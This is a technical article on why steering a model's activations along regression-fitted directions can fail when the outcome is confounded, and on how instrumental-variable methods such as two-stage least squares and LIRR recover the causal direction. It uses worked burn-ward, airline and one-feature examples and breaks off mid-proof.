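# Steering along regression directions when the outcome is confounded

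## What it means to steer a model along a fitted direction

Steering means changing a trained model's output by editing its activations while it runs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, layer after layer, before it produces the next word. To get more cheerful answers, for example, someone can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer and let the model continue from there. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the model), doesn't change the model's parameters, and takes little computation to apply.

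Regression is an obvious way to choose a steering vector. The researcher records the outcome of interest for many inputs, fits an equation that predicts the outcome from the activations, and pushes the activations along the fitted coefficients. The coefficients describe how activations and outcome vary together in the collected data, whereas steering changes the activations on purpose. If an unmeasured factor influenced both the activations and the outcome in those data, the coefficients also reflect its influence. Steering along them can then do nothing, do less than it should, or make the outcome worse.

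### Learned features and directions

The regression uses the learned features D, the vector that a trained encoder or a model layer assigns to an input. D might hold the few thousand activations of one language-model layer at one word, or a short summary, say four numbers, that an encoder network computes from a free-text description of a patient's treatment. Because the network learned these features from data, a single coordinate of D may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

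A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the result as a sparse combination of thousands of latent features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers hope each latent stands for a single concept. Each latent also has its own direction in activation space. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations, or ablate the latent by setting it to zero.

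Steering along a fitted direction assumes that directions in a model's activations correspond to concepts. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates it into three claims: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, adding a vector along some direction changes the output accordingly, and the activations are sums of such directions. A regression tests only whether the outcome can be read off the features, not whether adding the fitted direction changes the output. The hypothesis also has exceptions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) mentions that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, which does not follow the circle from one day to the next.

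### The usual recipe

Steering replaces D with D + s·u, where u is a unit vector and s is the step size. A practitioner who takes u from a regression goes through five steps.

1. Collect a set of inputs and record the outcome Y for each.
2. Run every input through the encoder or the model and save its features D.
3. Regress Y on D. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With thousands of features and a few hundred cases many different coefficient vectors fit equally well, so people add a penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression, or LASSO, which sets most of them to zero).
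4. Divide the coefficient vector by its own length. What remains is a pure direction, u, and s alone controls the strength of the push.
5. Add s·u to the features of new inputs.

After the push, a language model's remaining layers run on the edited activations. If D instead summarises a course of treatment, a decoder turns D + s·u back into a description of a different treatment, which someone would then have to carry out.

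Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, followed this procedure closely. They used questionnaire answers from 272 Taiwanese university students on 16 subscales, including loneliness and life satisfaction. For each subscale, they fitted a ridge regression of the students' scores on a language model's activations for those students and scaled the weights to unit length. They then added the resulting direction to the activations at the last prompt position, with steps between −2 and 2, and recorded how the model's own questionnaire answers shifted.

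The regressions predicted reasonably well. In Llama 8B Instruct, a mid-sized open model, predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.2 on held-out students for 13 of the 16 subscales. The steering results were more modest. The study tested whether steering along one trait's direction changed the answers on other traits in a way that matched the correlations between traits among the students. In one run the match was r = 0.28 (p = 0.009). Another run on the same model gave a weaker match, and the results were sensitive to the choice of layer. Hsu and colleagues call the experiments exploratory, which seems right, and their measure of successful steering was itself a table of correlations among the students' traits.

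The choice of step size can also make results misleading. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average length of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The average was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A step of 2 would be about 6 per cent of the length of the Llama vector but only about 0.1 per cent of the Qwen one, so a null result may only mean that the step was too small. Too large a step makes the text incoherent, as Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) point out in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, so practitioners search for a value in between.

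Some methods do not use the regression coefficients directly. *CorrSteer* (2025) chooses which SAE features to steer by their correlation with the task outcome, and sets how strongly to steer each one from its average activation on successful examples. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) ranks SAE features by their coefficients in a penalised logistic regression and treats the top ones as candidates for a causal test. According to Torop and colleagues, the most common steering vector is computed without regression, as the average activation on texts that show a concept minus the average on texts that do not.

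These variants have the same problem because they all start from the same observed covariation. Guo and colleagues note that, for a single feature and a fixed outcome, the regression coefficient is a rescaled correlation. When the outcome takes two values, it is also a rescaled difference in averages.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A regression estimates E[Y | D = d], the average outcome among inputs whose features happen to equal d. Someone who steers needs a different number, the average outcome if one set the features to d regardless of what they would otherwise have been. Causal-inference researchers write this as E[Y | do(D = d)]. Guo and colleagues describe the mismatch in SAE work: "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional."

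A regression coefficient can be far from the causal effect when the outcome is confounded. In the hospital studied in *Association Between Rehabilitation Frequency and Functional Outcomes After Burn Injury*, patients in intensive care received the most frequent therapy and had the worst scars, but they also had the largest and deepest burns. Regressing scarring on therapy without accounting for burn severity would therefore make therapy appear to cause scarring, which is implausible.

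Suppose each weekly session of therapy adds 2 points to a healing score. Patients with mild burns would score 70 without therapy and get 2 sessions, so they reach 74. Patients with severe burns would score 40 without therapy and get 10 sessions, so they reach 60. An analyst who sees only sessions and scores finds that patients with 8 more sessions score 14 points lower, a slope of −1.75 per session. Following that slope to raise the score means cutting therapy, but each session cut lowers the patient's score by 2 points.

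Severity is the hidden confounder in this example. A hidden confounder, U, is an unobserved variable that influences both the learned features and the outcome. The ward may well have recorded severity, but it still confounds the regression because the regression does not include it.

More severe illness also produces more documentation, which matters when D comes from text. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' rating of physical health, where higher classes are sicker, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as patients in the healthiest class. *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* cites studies in which patients who died had tended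 to receive more comments on their vital signs, and suggests that the severity of their condition may have prompted the comments. An encoder trained on such records could easily pick up the volume of comments, and a regression of survival on its features would then give that volume a negative coefficient. Deleting the comments would not help any patient, so the push is useless here, whereas in the therapy example the same confounder makes it harmful.

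If we know the true effects of the features, we can calculate exactly what a push does. Let θ be the causal direction, the vector of effects that each feature has on the outcome when somebody sets it. If the effects are linear, a push of size s along a unit vector u changes the expected outcome by s·θᵀu, which equals s·‖θ‖ times the cosine of the angle between u and θ. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) works in this setting and derives a gain of s·‖θ‖ for u = θ/‖θ‖. No other direction gives a larger gain for the same step size. A direction 60 degrees from θ gives half the gain, one at right angles has no effect, and one beyond a right angle lowers the expected outcome.

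The effect of steering therefore depends on the angle between the regression direction and θ. OLS estimates θ plus an error, called omitted-variable bias, that depends on how the features covary with whatever the regression leaves out. An instrument is a source of variation in the features that is unrelated to the hidden confounder U and affects the outcome only through the features. With an instrument, we can sometimes recover θ without measuring U.

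### Outcomes in the world and outcomes inside the model

Much depends on what Y is. Lin and colleagues consider a patient's treatment pathway and outcome, where unobserved causes affect both. The same problem can arise with news. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes work by Movva and colleagues, who train an SAE on numerical summaries of texts such as headlines, select the latents that predict how much engagement a headline receives, and turn these into hypotheses of the form "headlines that contain this concept receive more engagement". These are fine as hypotheses, but a dramatic event gives editors a reason to write dramatic words and readers a reason to click, and a data set of headlines and clicks doesn't record how dramatic the event was. Using the same words in a headline for a dull story may not bring more clicks.

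With outcomes like these, the confounder is outside the model. The model's activations may not encode it, and perhaps nobody ever measured it. The analyst also cannot observe how the same patient would have fared with different features.

The situation changes when Y is the model's own output, such as the probability it assigns to a given answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a neural network as a deterministic causal system, in which the input determines the activations of the first layer, each layer determines the next, and the last layer determines the output. Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, writing the log-probability of a given answer as a fixed function of the activations at the edited layer, at every position in the text after the first. Anything in the prompt that affects the answer from that layer onwards must pass through those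 activations, and a researcher can read and edit all of them.

Common causes can also confound a regression on a model's activations. A prompt about Turkey changes many activations at once, and a regression on only a few of them will attribute the others' effects to those few. Here, though, the omitted variables are the model's other activations, which are accessible. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a latent is active at some earlier words but never at the last one. A regression that uses only the last position implies that switching the latent off everywhere changes nothing, however large its effect through the earlier words. Omitted features can also distort a regression at a single position. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that models store many features in overlapping directions, and that a direction fitted to a finite data set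 may pick up other factors that occur alongside the target concept.

Including all the activations in the regression does not solve the confounding problem, because ordinary prompts leave the activations unvaried in many of the directions a researcher might want to push, and a regression cannot estimate the effect of a change that never occurs in its data. A researcher with access to the model can instead make the edit, run the model and look at the new output. For small edits, it is enough to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. The resulting estimate of an edit's first-order effect is called its intervention attribution.

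In practice, people often mix the two situations. Hsu and colleagues, for example, used the scores of students in Taiwan as the outcome in their regression, but steered the model's answers. Their coefficients describe how the activations line up with those scores. Only the steering runs provide evidence on whether the model's answers depend on the same direction, and they don't show what would change a student's loneliness. Work with mean-difference vectors often has the same mismatch, since the labels classify texts while steering acts on what the model writes.

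A proof can show what follows from its assumptions, and a simulation with a known truth and a built-in confounder can show how large a method's error is. Editing a language model as it runs can show how the edit changes that model's output, but it provides no evidence about patients or readers. A study that adjusts for confounders or traces mediation (the route by which an effect travels) can provide evidence about outcomes in the world, if one accepts that it measured the causes that matter.

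## Theory: why ordinary regression can give the wrong direction

### What least squares converges to

Lin and colleagues split the outcome into two parts:

Y = θᵀD + η

The first part is the effect of the learned features. The second, η, is everything else that affects the outcome, including the effect of the hidden confounder. In the burn example, η is the healing score a patient would reach without therapy, and it is negatively correlated with the number of sessions.

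To keep the algebra short, let D and η both have mean zero. With unlimited data, OLS finds the vector w that minimises E[(Y − wᵀD)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Cov(D) w = Cov(D, Y)

where Cov(D) is the table of variances and covariances of the features, and Cov(D, Y) lists the covariance of each feature with the outcome. Replacing Y by θᵀD + η turns the right-hand side into Cov(D)θ + Cov(D, η). If no feature is an exact combination of the others, Cov(D) has an inverse, and multiplying by it gives the OLS limit:

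θ_OLS = θ + Cov(D)⁻¹ Cov(D, η)

The second term, b, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if every feature is uncorrelated with η. The formula is standard in econometrics, and Bruce Hansen derives it in the chapter *Instrumental Variables* of his textbook *Econometrics*.

A larger sample does not remove b. As the sample grows, the estimated covariances converge to their true values, so the fitted coefficients converge to θ + b and the confidence interval around θ + b narrows. Hansen points out that "bias" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the problem is inconsistency, meaning that the estimate does not converge to θ.

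Inspecting the regression also does little to reveal confounding. OLS residuals are uncorrelated with the features by construction, even when η is correlated with them. *Confounder Detection in High Dimensional Linear Models* (2018) points out that a coefficient can be statistically significant either because the feature affects the outcome or because a hidden cause affects both, and that regression cannot rule out the second explanation.

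A more flexible model does not solve the problem. In *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) allow the treatment D to affect the outcome Y through any function, and let an unobserved confounder add a term to both D and Y. A neural network fitted to unlimited data would still estimate E[Y | D = d] rather than E[Y | do(D = d)], because its predictions include the confounder's average contribution to Y among cases observed with D = d.

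The bias also has a shape, which matters for steering because it determines where the push goes. Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, work out the case of a single confounder. Suppose U has variance 1 and shifts the features by gU, where g is a vector, and suppose it also adds cU to the outcome. Then

b = c · Cov(D)⁻¹ g

The inverse covariance gives extra weight to features that vary little for reasons other than U, because they track U most closely. Suppose U shifts two features equally, with g = (1, 1) and c = 1. Other causes, independent between the two features, add a variance of 4 to the first and 0.25 to the second. We calculate a bias of about 0.05 on the first feature and 0.76 on the second. This bias arises even if neither feature affects the outcome.

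In a follow-up paper, *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2018) find that confounding and overfitting both push regression vectors mainly into the directions in which the features vary least. This tendency has exceptions. If the other causes vary equally in all directions, the 2017 formula puts b along g, which is then the direction of greatest variance. Where the tendency holds, steering has an additional problem, because a push of a given length takes the features further outside the range of the data along a low-variance direction than along a high-variance one.

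The same formula applies when the outcome is the model's own output, but η has different contents. If the regression omits activations W that have effects γ on the output, the bias is Cov(D)⁻¹ Cov(D, W)γ under a linear approximation. An encoder can cause the same problem for outcomes in the world by dropping information that affects them, such as the colour of a digit.

### What a push along the regression direction does

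The confounder has had its influence before the push, so steering leaves η where it was and changes the expected outcome by s·θᵀu, as before. The rest of the algebra in this part, and the worked numbers from here on, are calculations made here and do not come from the cited works. Putting u = θ_OLS/‖θ_OLS‖ into the expression gives the change for a unit step:

θᵀθ_OLS / ‖θ_OLS‖ = (‖θ‖² + θᵀb) / ‖θ_OLS‖

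The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator alone. Steering backfires exactly when

θᵀb < −‖θ‖²

The condition holds when the bias b has a component that points opposite to θ and is longer than θ. In the therapy example, the true effect is 2 and the fitted slope is −1.75, so b = −1.75 − 2 = −3.75. This meets the condition because 2 × (−3.75) = −7.5, which is well below −2² = −4.

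The condition also implies that b cannot reverse the push if it is shorter than θ, whatever its orientation. If b is half as long as θ, the regression direction is at most 30 degrees away from θ and keeps at least about 87 per cent of the best possible gain. So steering still works under modest confounding, at least in the coordinates used to measure these lengths.

With θ = (1, 0), so that only the first feature matters, four different biases lead to four different results:

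| Case | b | θ_OLS | Gain the regression predicts for a unit step | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, wrong size | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Weakened and off-target | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| No effect | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reversed | (−1.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 1.12 | −0.45 |

The predicted gain equals the length of θ_OLS, so it is positive in every row. A practitioner who looks only at the fitted coefficients will expect an improvement in all four cases.

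**Confounding can distort the size of a coefficient without changing its sign.** In Hansen's example, people with more ability tend to stay in education longer and earn more, so a regression of wages on schooling would overstate the effect of another year of schooling but still get the sign right. Because the steering recipe scales the coefficients to unit length, an error of this kind doesn't affect the direction of the push. It matters only when someone uses the coefficients to forecast the benefit or choose the step size. Noise in the measurement of a single feature has a similar effect without any confounder. It shrinks the slope by the share of the feature's variance that is noise, and cannot change its sign. Hansen cautions that with several regressors and several possible sources of correlation, even the sign of the bias on schooling is uncertain.

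Steering can be **weakened and off-target** when part of the push goes into features that do not affect the outcome. In the table, a unit step raises the outcome by 0.71 but also moves the second feature by 0.71. In a language model, that extra movement may change the text in unwanted ways.

Steering along the regression direction has **no effect** if that direction is at right angles to θ, as in the table. With a single feature, the bias can instead cancel the effect exactly, which makes the slope zero. Hansen illustrates this with a market in which a one-unit rise in price lowers the quantity demanded by one unit and raises the quantity supplied by one unit. Random shifts in both curves produce four combinations of price and quantity, and the regression line through them is flat, although price affects both buyers and sellers. In a real sample, the estimated slope will be slightly above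 or below zero by chance, and the usual recipe, which scales it to unit length, turns that chance error into a full-strength push in one direction or the other.

Confounding can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes airline ticket data in which holidays raise both prices and sales. An algorithm trained on such data can wrongly infer that higher prices always increase sales, and a policy built on it would raise prices to sell more tickets.

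If the bias b pointed in a random direction and there were many features, it would usually dilute the gain and rarely reverse it. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so b would need to be about 60 times as long as θ before its component along θ could reverse the push. A random bias three times as long as θ leaves about 32 per cent of the best possible gain.

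But there is often a reason for the bias to have the opposite sign to θ. In the burn and airline examples, the people who set D are responding to the same circumstances that affect the outcome, and their response ties the sign of the bias to the sign of the effect. Reversal is the most serious worry when people choose a treatment because a case looks bad.

### A one-feature example

Let Z and U be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let

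D = Z + U

Y = D − 3U

Raising D by 1 while holding U fixed raises Y by 1, so the true effect is 1. But the OLS slope is −1/2, because D has variance 2 and its covariance with Y = Z − 2U is 1 − 2 = −1. The bias formula gives the same slope, 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, because the covariance of η = −3U with D is −3.

This happens because cases with a high D also tend to have a high U. Among cases with D = 2, for instance, U averages 1, so the average outcome is 2 − 3 = −1. An analyst who sees only D and Y finds lower outcomes at higher values of D.

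Following the fitted slope means pushing D down. A unit step lowers every outcome by 1, where the regression predicted a gain of 0.5. With 100 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from roughly −0.79 to −0.21, and with 10,000 cases from −0.53 to −0.47. The larger study is more certain of the wrong sign. Ridge regression or LASSO would only pull −0.5 towards zero, and unless LASSO removes the feature altogether, scaling to unit length restores the same downward push. (The part of D that comes from Z does carry the right answer: the covariance of Z with Y divided by its covariance with D is 1.)

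If the confounder has strength k instead of 3, and p is the share of D's variance that comes from U, the slope is 1 − kp, which is negative when kp exceeds 1. With p = 1/2, the slope is 1/2 for k = 1, zero for k = 2 and −1/2 for k = 3. Keeping k at 3 but raising the variance of Z from 1 to 9 lowers p to 1/10, and the slope rises to 0.7. Even a strong confounder can therefore leave the sign correct if most of the feature's variance comes from other sources, while a moderately strong one can reverse it if most of the variance comes from the confounder.

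### The sign can depend on the coordinates

With one feature, the data alone determine the sign of the push, but with two or more, the sign also depends on how the encoder happens to represent them.

Replacing D with D̃ = PD, where P is an invertible matrix, loses no information, and a decoder can undo the change. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that even in a fully trained network with a fixed input–output function, the internal representations are determined only up to invertible linear maps, so the angles between directions depend on the chosen parameterisation. Lin and colleagues' method for learning features in a linear model also recovers them only up to an invertible matrix.

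In the new coordinates the true effects become (P⁻¹)ᵀθ, as Lin and colleagues show. The OLS coefficients change in the same way, because the regression's predictions have to stay the same. A unit step along the new regression direction then changes the expected outcome by an amount proportional to

θᵀMθ_OLS, where M = (PᵀP)⁻¹

M is positive definite, meaning vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v. Every positive definite M comes from some choice of P.

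Take θ = (1, 0) and θ_OLS = (0.5, 1). In the original coordinates M is the identity matrix, and the product is +0.5, so steering helps. Now let

M = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

The product becomes 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so steering does harm. A unit step along the coefficient vector gains 0.45 in the old coordinates and loses 0.68 in the new ones.

This M can come from a change of coordinates that keeps the first feature and replaces the second with (D₂ + 0.9D₁)/0.436. The first feature's true effect on the outcome is still 1. But because the new second feature contains part of the first, the regression coefficient on the first must drop from 0.5 to −0.4 to keep the predictions the same. Steering along the new coefficients therefore pushes the first feature down.

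Changing a feature's units can flip the sign of the inner product of θ and θ_OLS, and so reverse the effect of steering along θ_OLS. Let θ = (1, 1) and θ_OLS = (1, −0.5), which gives an inner product of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Recording the second feature in units twice as large halves its values and doubles both of its coefficients. The vectors become (1, 2) and (1, −1), and their inner product is 1 − 2 = −1. People routinely rescale features to equal variance before fitting a penalised regression, and may not realise that this can change which way they should steer.

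Ordinary regression can give the wrong steering direction because a coefficient vector and a steering vector are different kinds of object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, compare how the two transform when activations h become Ah. A displacement v, which is added to the activations, becomes Av, while a vector w of readout weights becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. They prove that no rule for turning weights into displacements works in all coordinate systems unless one first chooses an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Adding regression coefficients to activations amounts to choosing the dot product in whatever coordinates the features have.

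A trained language model has one definite set of coordinates, so a given push through it has one definite effect, which can be measured. But that gives no reason to expect the sign to be favourable in those coordinates. In some parts of a model, the choice of coordinates is also plainly arbitrary. Yao and colleagues consider the query and key vectors, which an attention layer multiplies together to weigh earlier words. In standard dot-product attention, one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing anything the model computes, so angles measured in either space don't reflect the model's function. This particular freedom does not extend to the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

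The causal direction doesn't have this weakness, because if θ_OLS equals θ, the product is θᵀMθ, which is positive for every M. The path through feature space and the size of the gain still depend on the coordinates, but the outcome always improves. Lin and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for their linear method, where a push of size s raises the expected outcome by s·‖(P⁻¹)ᵀθ‖ for any P. *FishBack* (2026) gives a related result for language models. If the coefficient vector for a concept is right and only the inner product is wrong, the step still achieves the intended linear change in the concept, but it is usually less efficient than the best step.

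Only positive multiples of θ help in every coordinate system. For any vector that is not parallel to θ, some M makes the product positive and another makes it negative. Of the four cases in the table, therefore, only "right direction, wrong size" stays the same under every change of coordinates. The other three depend on the encoder as well as the regression, so retraining the encoder could move a result from one row to another.

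### Why good held-out prediction does not vouch for the direction

A regression can predict held-out cases well even when its coefficients reflect the confounder. Held-out cases from the same source contain the same link between U and D, so a model that uses the link predicts them better than one that does not.

The one-feature example makes the point rather starkly. The table gives the average squared error of three prediction rules, first on new cases from the same source, then on cases where somebody sets D at random with the same variance as before:

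| Prediction for Y | Same source | D set at random |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 × D (the OLS slope) | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 0 (always guess the mean) | 5 | 11 |
| 1 × D (the true effect) | 9 | 9 |

On held-out data from the same source, the true effect predicts worse than ignoring D. In larger examples too, the causal coefficients predict worse than the confounded ones whenever b is not zero, because OLS converges by definition to the best linear predictor. Choosing among candidate directions by held-out accuracy therefore favors the biased ones.

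Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) make a stronger version of the argument. If the features and the outcome are jointly normal, a model with no confounder fits the data perfectly, with the OLS coefficients as the causal effects. In the one-feature example, suppose Y were −0.5 × D plus independent noise with variance 4.5. The joint distribution of D and Y would be the same as before, but pushing D down would now raise the outcome. No test on held-out pairs, however many there are, can show whether the push helps or harms, so in causal inference terms the data do not identify θ.

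Testing a regression on held-out data is still useful because it guards against overfitting, and if a regression can't predict new cases, there is no reason to trust its direction. But experiments on language models suggest that a direction that detects a property well may not be good for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment in held-out texts was not the best one for steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a model answer correctly more often, including the weights of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations). None changed the success rate consistently on held-out questions, though the evaluations were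 small. Neither result shows that confounding is the cause, since a poor choice of coordinates could produce the same gap between detection and steering.

Confounding can sometimes be detected from the data alone, but only with further assumptions. If the variables are not normally distributed, the OLS residuals can depend on the features even though they are uncorrelated with them, and this dependence is a warning sign of confounding. For data with many features, Janzing and Schölkopf propose a test that needs only covariances. It assumes that the true effects have no special relation to the directions in which the features vary most or least, so a systematic departure from this is taken as evidence of a confounder. That assumption is plausible when the effects and the covariances arise separately. It seems much less safe for a language model's activations and outputs, because the same training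 run shaped both. The test also estimates only how strong the confounding is, so it could give a practitioner reason to distrust a regression direction but would not supply a better one.

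## Theory: how an instrument recovers the causal direction

In the one-feature example, where D = Z + U, ordinary regression is biased because it uses all the variation in D, including the part that comes from the confounder U. An instrumental regression uses only the part that comes from Z.

In the airline data, holidays raise both ticket prices and sales, so Shao suggests the price of fuel as an instrument. Fuel costs change ticket prices but do not depend on how many people want to fly, and they affect sales only through ticket prices. If sales fall when expensive fuel raises ticket prices, then the higher ticket prices caused the fall.

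### What an instrument has to satisfy

Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus (2023), in *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation*, trace the method back to Philip Wright in 1928 and state three conditions:

1. Relevance: the instrument Z shifts the features D.
2. Independence: Z is independent of the hidden confounder U.
3. Exclusion: Z affects the outcome Y only through D.

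On a burn ward, the number of therapists on duty might serve as an instrument for the number of therapy sessions. It is relevant if patients get more sessions in well-staffed weeks, and independent if the hospital sets the rota without regard to how badly the current patients are burned. Exclusion fails if a well-staffed ward also changes dressings more often, because staffing then helps patients heal in a way other than through therapy.

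Relevance is easy to check by regressing D on Z. The other two conditions mostly have to be justified by argument. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, combine them into a single condition, which they call untestable, and warn that assigning Z at random does not guarantee it. One of their examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which gave men random numbers that determined their priority for conscription. The lottery number is an instrument for the effect of military service on later earnings. But if men with low numbers stayed in education to avoid the draft, the number would affect earnings other than through military service, even if the lottery was fair.

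Data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. Suppose a clinic randomly gives each patient one of two offers. Under the first offer, 80 per cent of patients take the treatment and recover. Under the second, 80 per cent take it and do not recover. If the offer affected recovery only through the treatment, at least 80 per cent of all patients would recover if treated and at least 80 per cent would not, which is impossible. Judea Pearl generalized this reasoning into an inequality in 1995, but it works only when the treatment is discrete, such as yes or no.

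Learned features are usually continuous. For continuous treatments, *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) proves Pearl's conjecture that no data set, however large, can show that the instrument is invalid if the functions linking Z, D and Y are unrestricted. The proof relies on very irregular functions, and Gunsilius also shows that assuming continuity makes validity testable in theory.

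A more practical check is possible when there are more instruments than features. If the effects are linear and the same in every case, different subsets of valid instruments should give the same estimates apart from sampling error, and an overidentification test measures how far the estimates differ. Similar estimates are weak reassurance, since instruments with a shared flaw can all give the same wrong answer. *A Consistent Variance Estimator for 2SLS When Instruments Identify Different LATEs* (2018) points out that a rejection is ambiguous too, because either an invalid instrument or effects that vary from case to case can cause it.

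### Finishing the one-feature example

The example had Y = D − 3U, with a true effect of 1 and an OLS slope of −1/2. Because Z is independent of U,

Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, D) − 3 Cov(Z, U) = Cov(Z, D)

Both covariances equal 1, so the instrumental estimate Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, D) is 1, the true effect. The analyst does not need to observe U or know that its coefficient is −3.

The same ratio shows what happens when a condition fails. The estimate would be 0.73 if Z and U had a correlation of 0.1, zero at a correlation of 0.5, and negative above that.

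Suppose exclusion fails because Z has a direct effect δZ on the outcome, and let D = πZ + U, where π measures how strongly Z shifts D. The estimate becomes 1 + δ/π. With δ = −0.5, the estimate is 0.5 when π = 1, which still has the right sign, but −1.5 when π = 0.2. A small direct effect can therefore reverse the push if the instrument barely moves the feature, and a larger sample does not fix this.

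### Two-stage least squares

With several features, the instrumental estimate is the vector θ that solves

E[Z(Y − θᵀD)] = 0

when all variables have mean zero. The expression in brackets is η, the rest of the outcome, and the equation requires it to be uncorrelated with every instrument. OLS solves E[D(Y − wᵀD)] = 0 instead, with the features in place of the instruments.

Two-stage least squares (2SLS) turns the condition into a pair of ordinary regressions. The first stage regresses each feature on all the instruments and saves the predicted values D̂. The second stage regresses Y on D̂. Since D̂ is built only from Z, it contains none of the confounder, at least when the sample is very large. With one case per row in the matrices, Ailer and colleagues write the estimator as

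θ̂ = (DᵀHD)⁻¹ DᵀHy, where H = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ

The matrix H does the work of the first stage: HD is D̂.

Take two features, D₁ = Z₁ + U and D₂ = Z₂ + U, where Z₁, Z₂ and U are independent with variance 1, and let Y = D₁ − 3U. The causal direction is (1, 0). OLS converges to (0, −1), which puts no weight on D₁, the only feature that affects Y, so steering along it has no effect on Y. The first stage of 2SLS gives the predictions D̂₁ = Z₁ and D̂₂ = Z₂. Regressing Y, which equals Z₁ − 2U, on these predictions gives (1, 0).

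We need the instrument Z only to estimate the direction θ. Once we have θ, anyone can shift the features of new cases along it without knowing their Z.

### LIRR, step by step

The examples so far take the features as given. In a hospital, the raw material may be a long numerical encoding X of each patient's treatment record, with far more coordinates than there are instruments. Lin and colleagues propose a linear method, Linear Instrument Regularized Representation (LIRR), that finds the features and the direction together. It assumes

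D = AZ + U

X = BD + B⊥V

Y = θᵀD + η

D contains the r aspects of the input that the k instruments shift. The matrix A describes how the instruments shift D, and the matrix B describes how D appears in the m coordinates of X. V is everything else in the record. It must be independent of Z, but it may be correlated with U and may affect the outcome. Its contribution to X is at right angles to the columns of B. On the ward, D might be the number of sessions and the length of stay, which staffing and free beds both influence, and V might include the patient's age and home town.

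The analyst observes Z, X and Y, but not D. LIRR then proceeds as follows.

1. Regress X on Z to get an m × k coefficient matrix C. Because U and V are independent of Z, C converges to BA.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of C, which writes it as C = LSRᵀ. The columns of L are perpendicular unit vectors, giving the directions in which the instruments move X. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly they move X in each direction, and R gives the matching combinations of instruments.
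3. Project the input onto these directions to get learned features, D̃ = LᵀX.
4. Run the instrumental regression of Y on D̃, solving E[Z(Y − θ̃ᵀD̃)] = 0.
5. Normalise the result, u = θ̃/‖θ̃‖, and steer by replacing X with X + s·Lu.

In the one-feature example, X consists of two numbers and B = (3, 4). The regression in step 1 returns C = (3, 4), which has length 5, so L = (0.6, 0.8) and the learned feature is D̃ = 5D. The instrumental regression gives θ̃ = 1/5, which is correct because raising D̃ by 1 raises D by 0.2. A unit push moves X by (0.6, 0.8) and raises the outcome by 0.2. An ordinary regression of Y on D̃ gives −0.1, and the negative sign reverses the push, so steering lowers the outcome by 0.2.

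### Why the guarantee holds when the features are only recovered up to P

In this small example, LIRR found 5D rather than D. In general it finds D̃ = PD, where P is some unknown invertible matrix, so a learned feature might mix the number of sessions with the length of stay. Theorem 3.1 of Lin and colleagues establishes that, despite this mixing, θ̃ = (P⁻¹)ᵀθ and the push changes the expected outcome to

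E[Y after the push] = E[Y] + s·‖(P⁻¹)ᵀθ‖

The theorem requires A to have full row rank (the instruments can move every feature in D separately), B and B⊥ to have full column rank, and no instrument to be an exact combination of the others.

The first step of the proof is to show that L and B span the same space in X. Every column of C = BA is a combination of the columns of B. Because A has full row rank, changing the instruments can produce any change in D, so every direction in B also appears in C. L is a basis for this same space. The remainder B⊥V is orthogonal to the space, so projecting X onto L removes it and leaves LᵀBD. Therefore P = LᵀB, which is invertible.

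Substituting D̃ = PD into the instrumental equation gives

E[ZZᵀ] Aᵀ(θ − Pᵀθ̃) = 0

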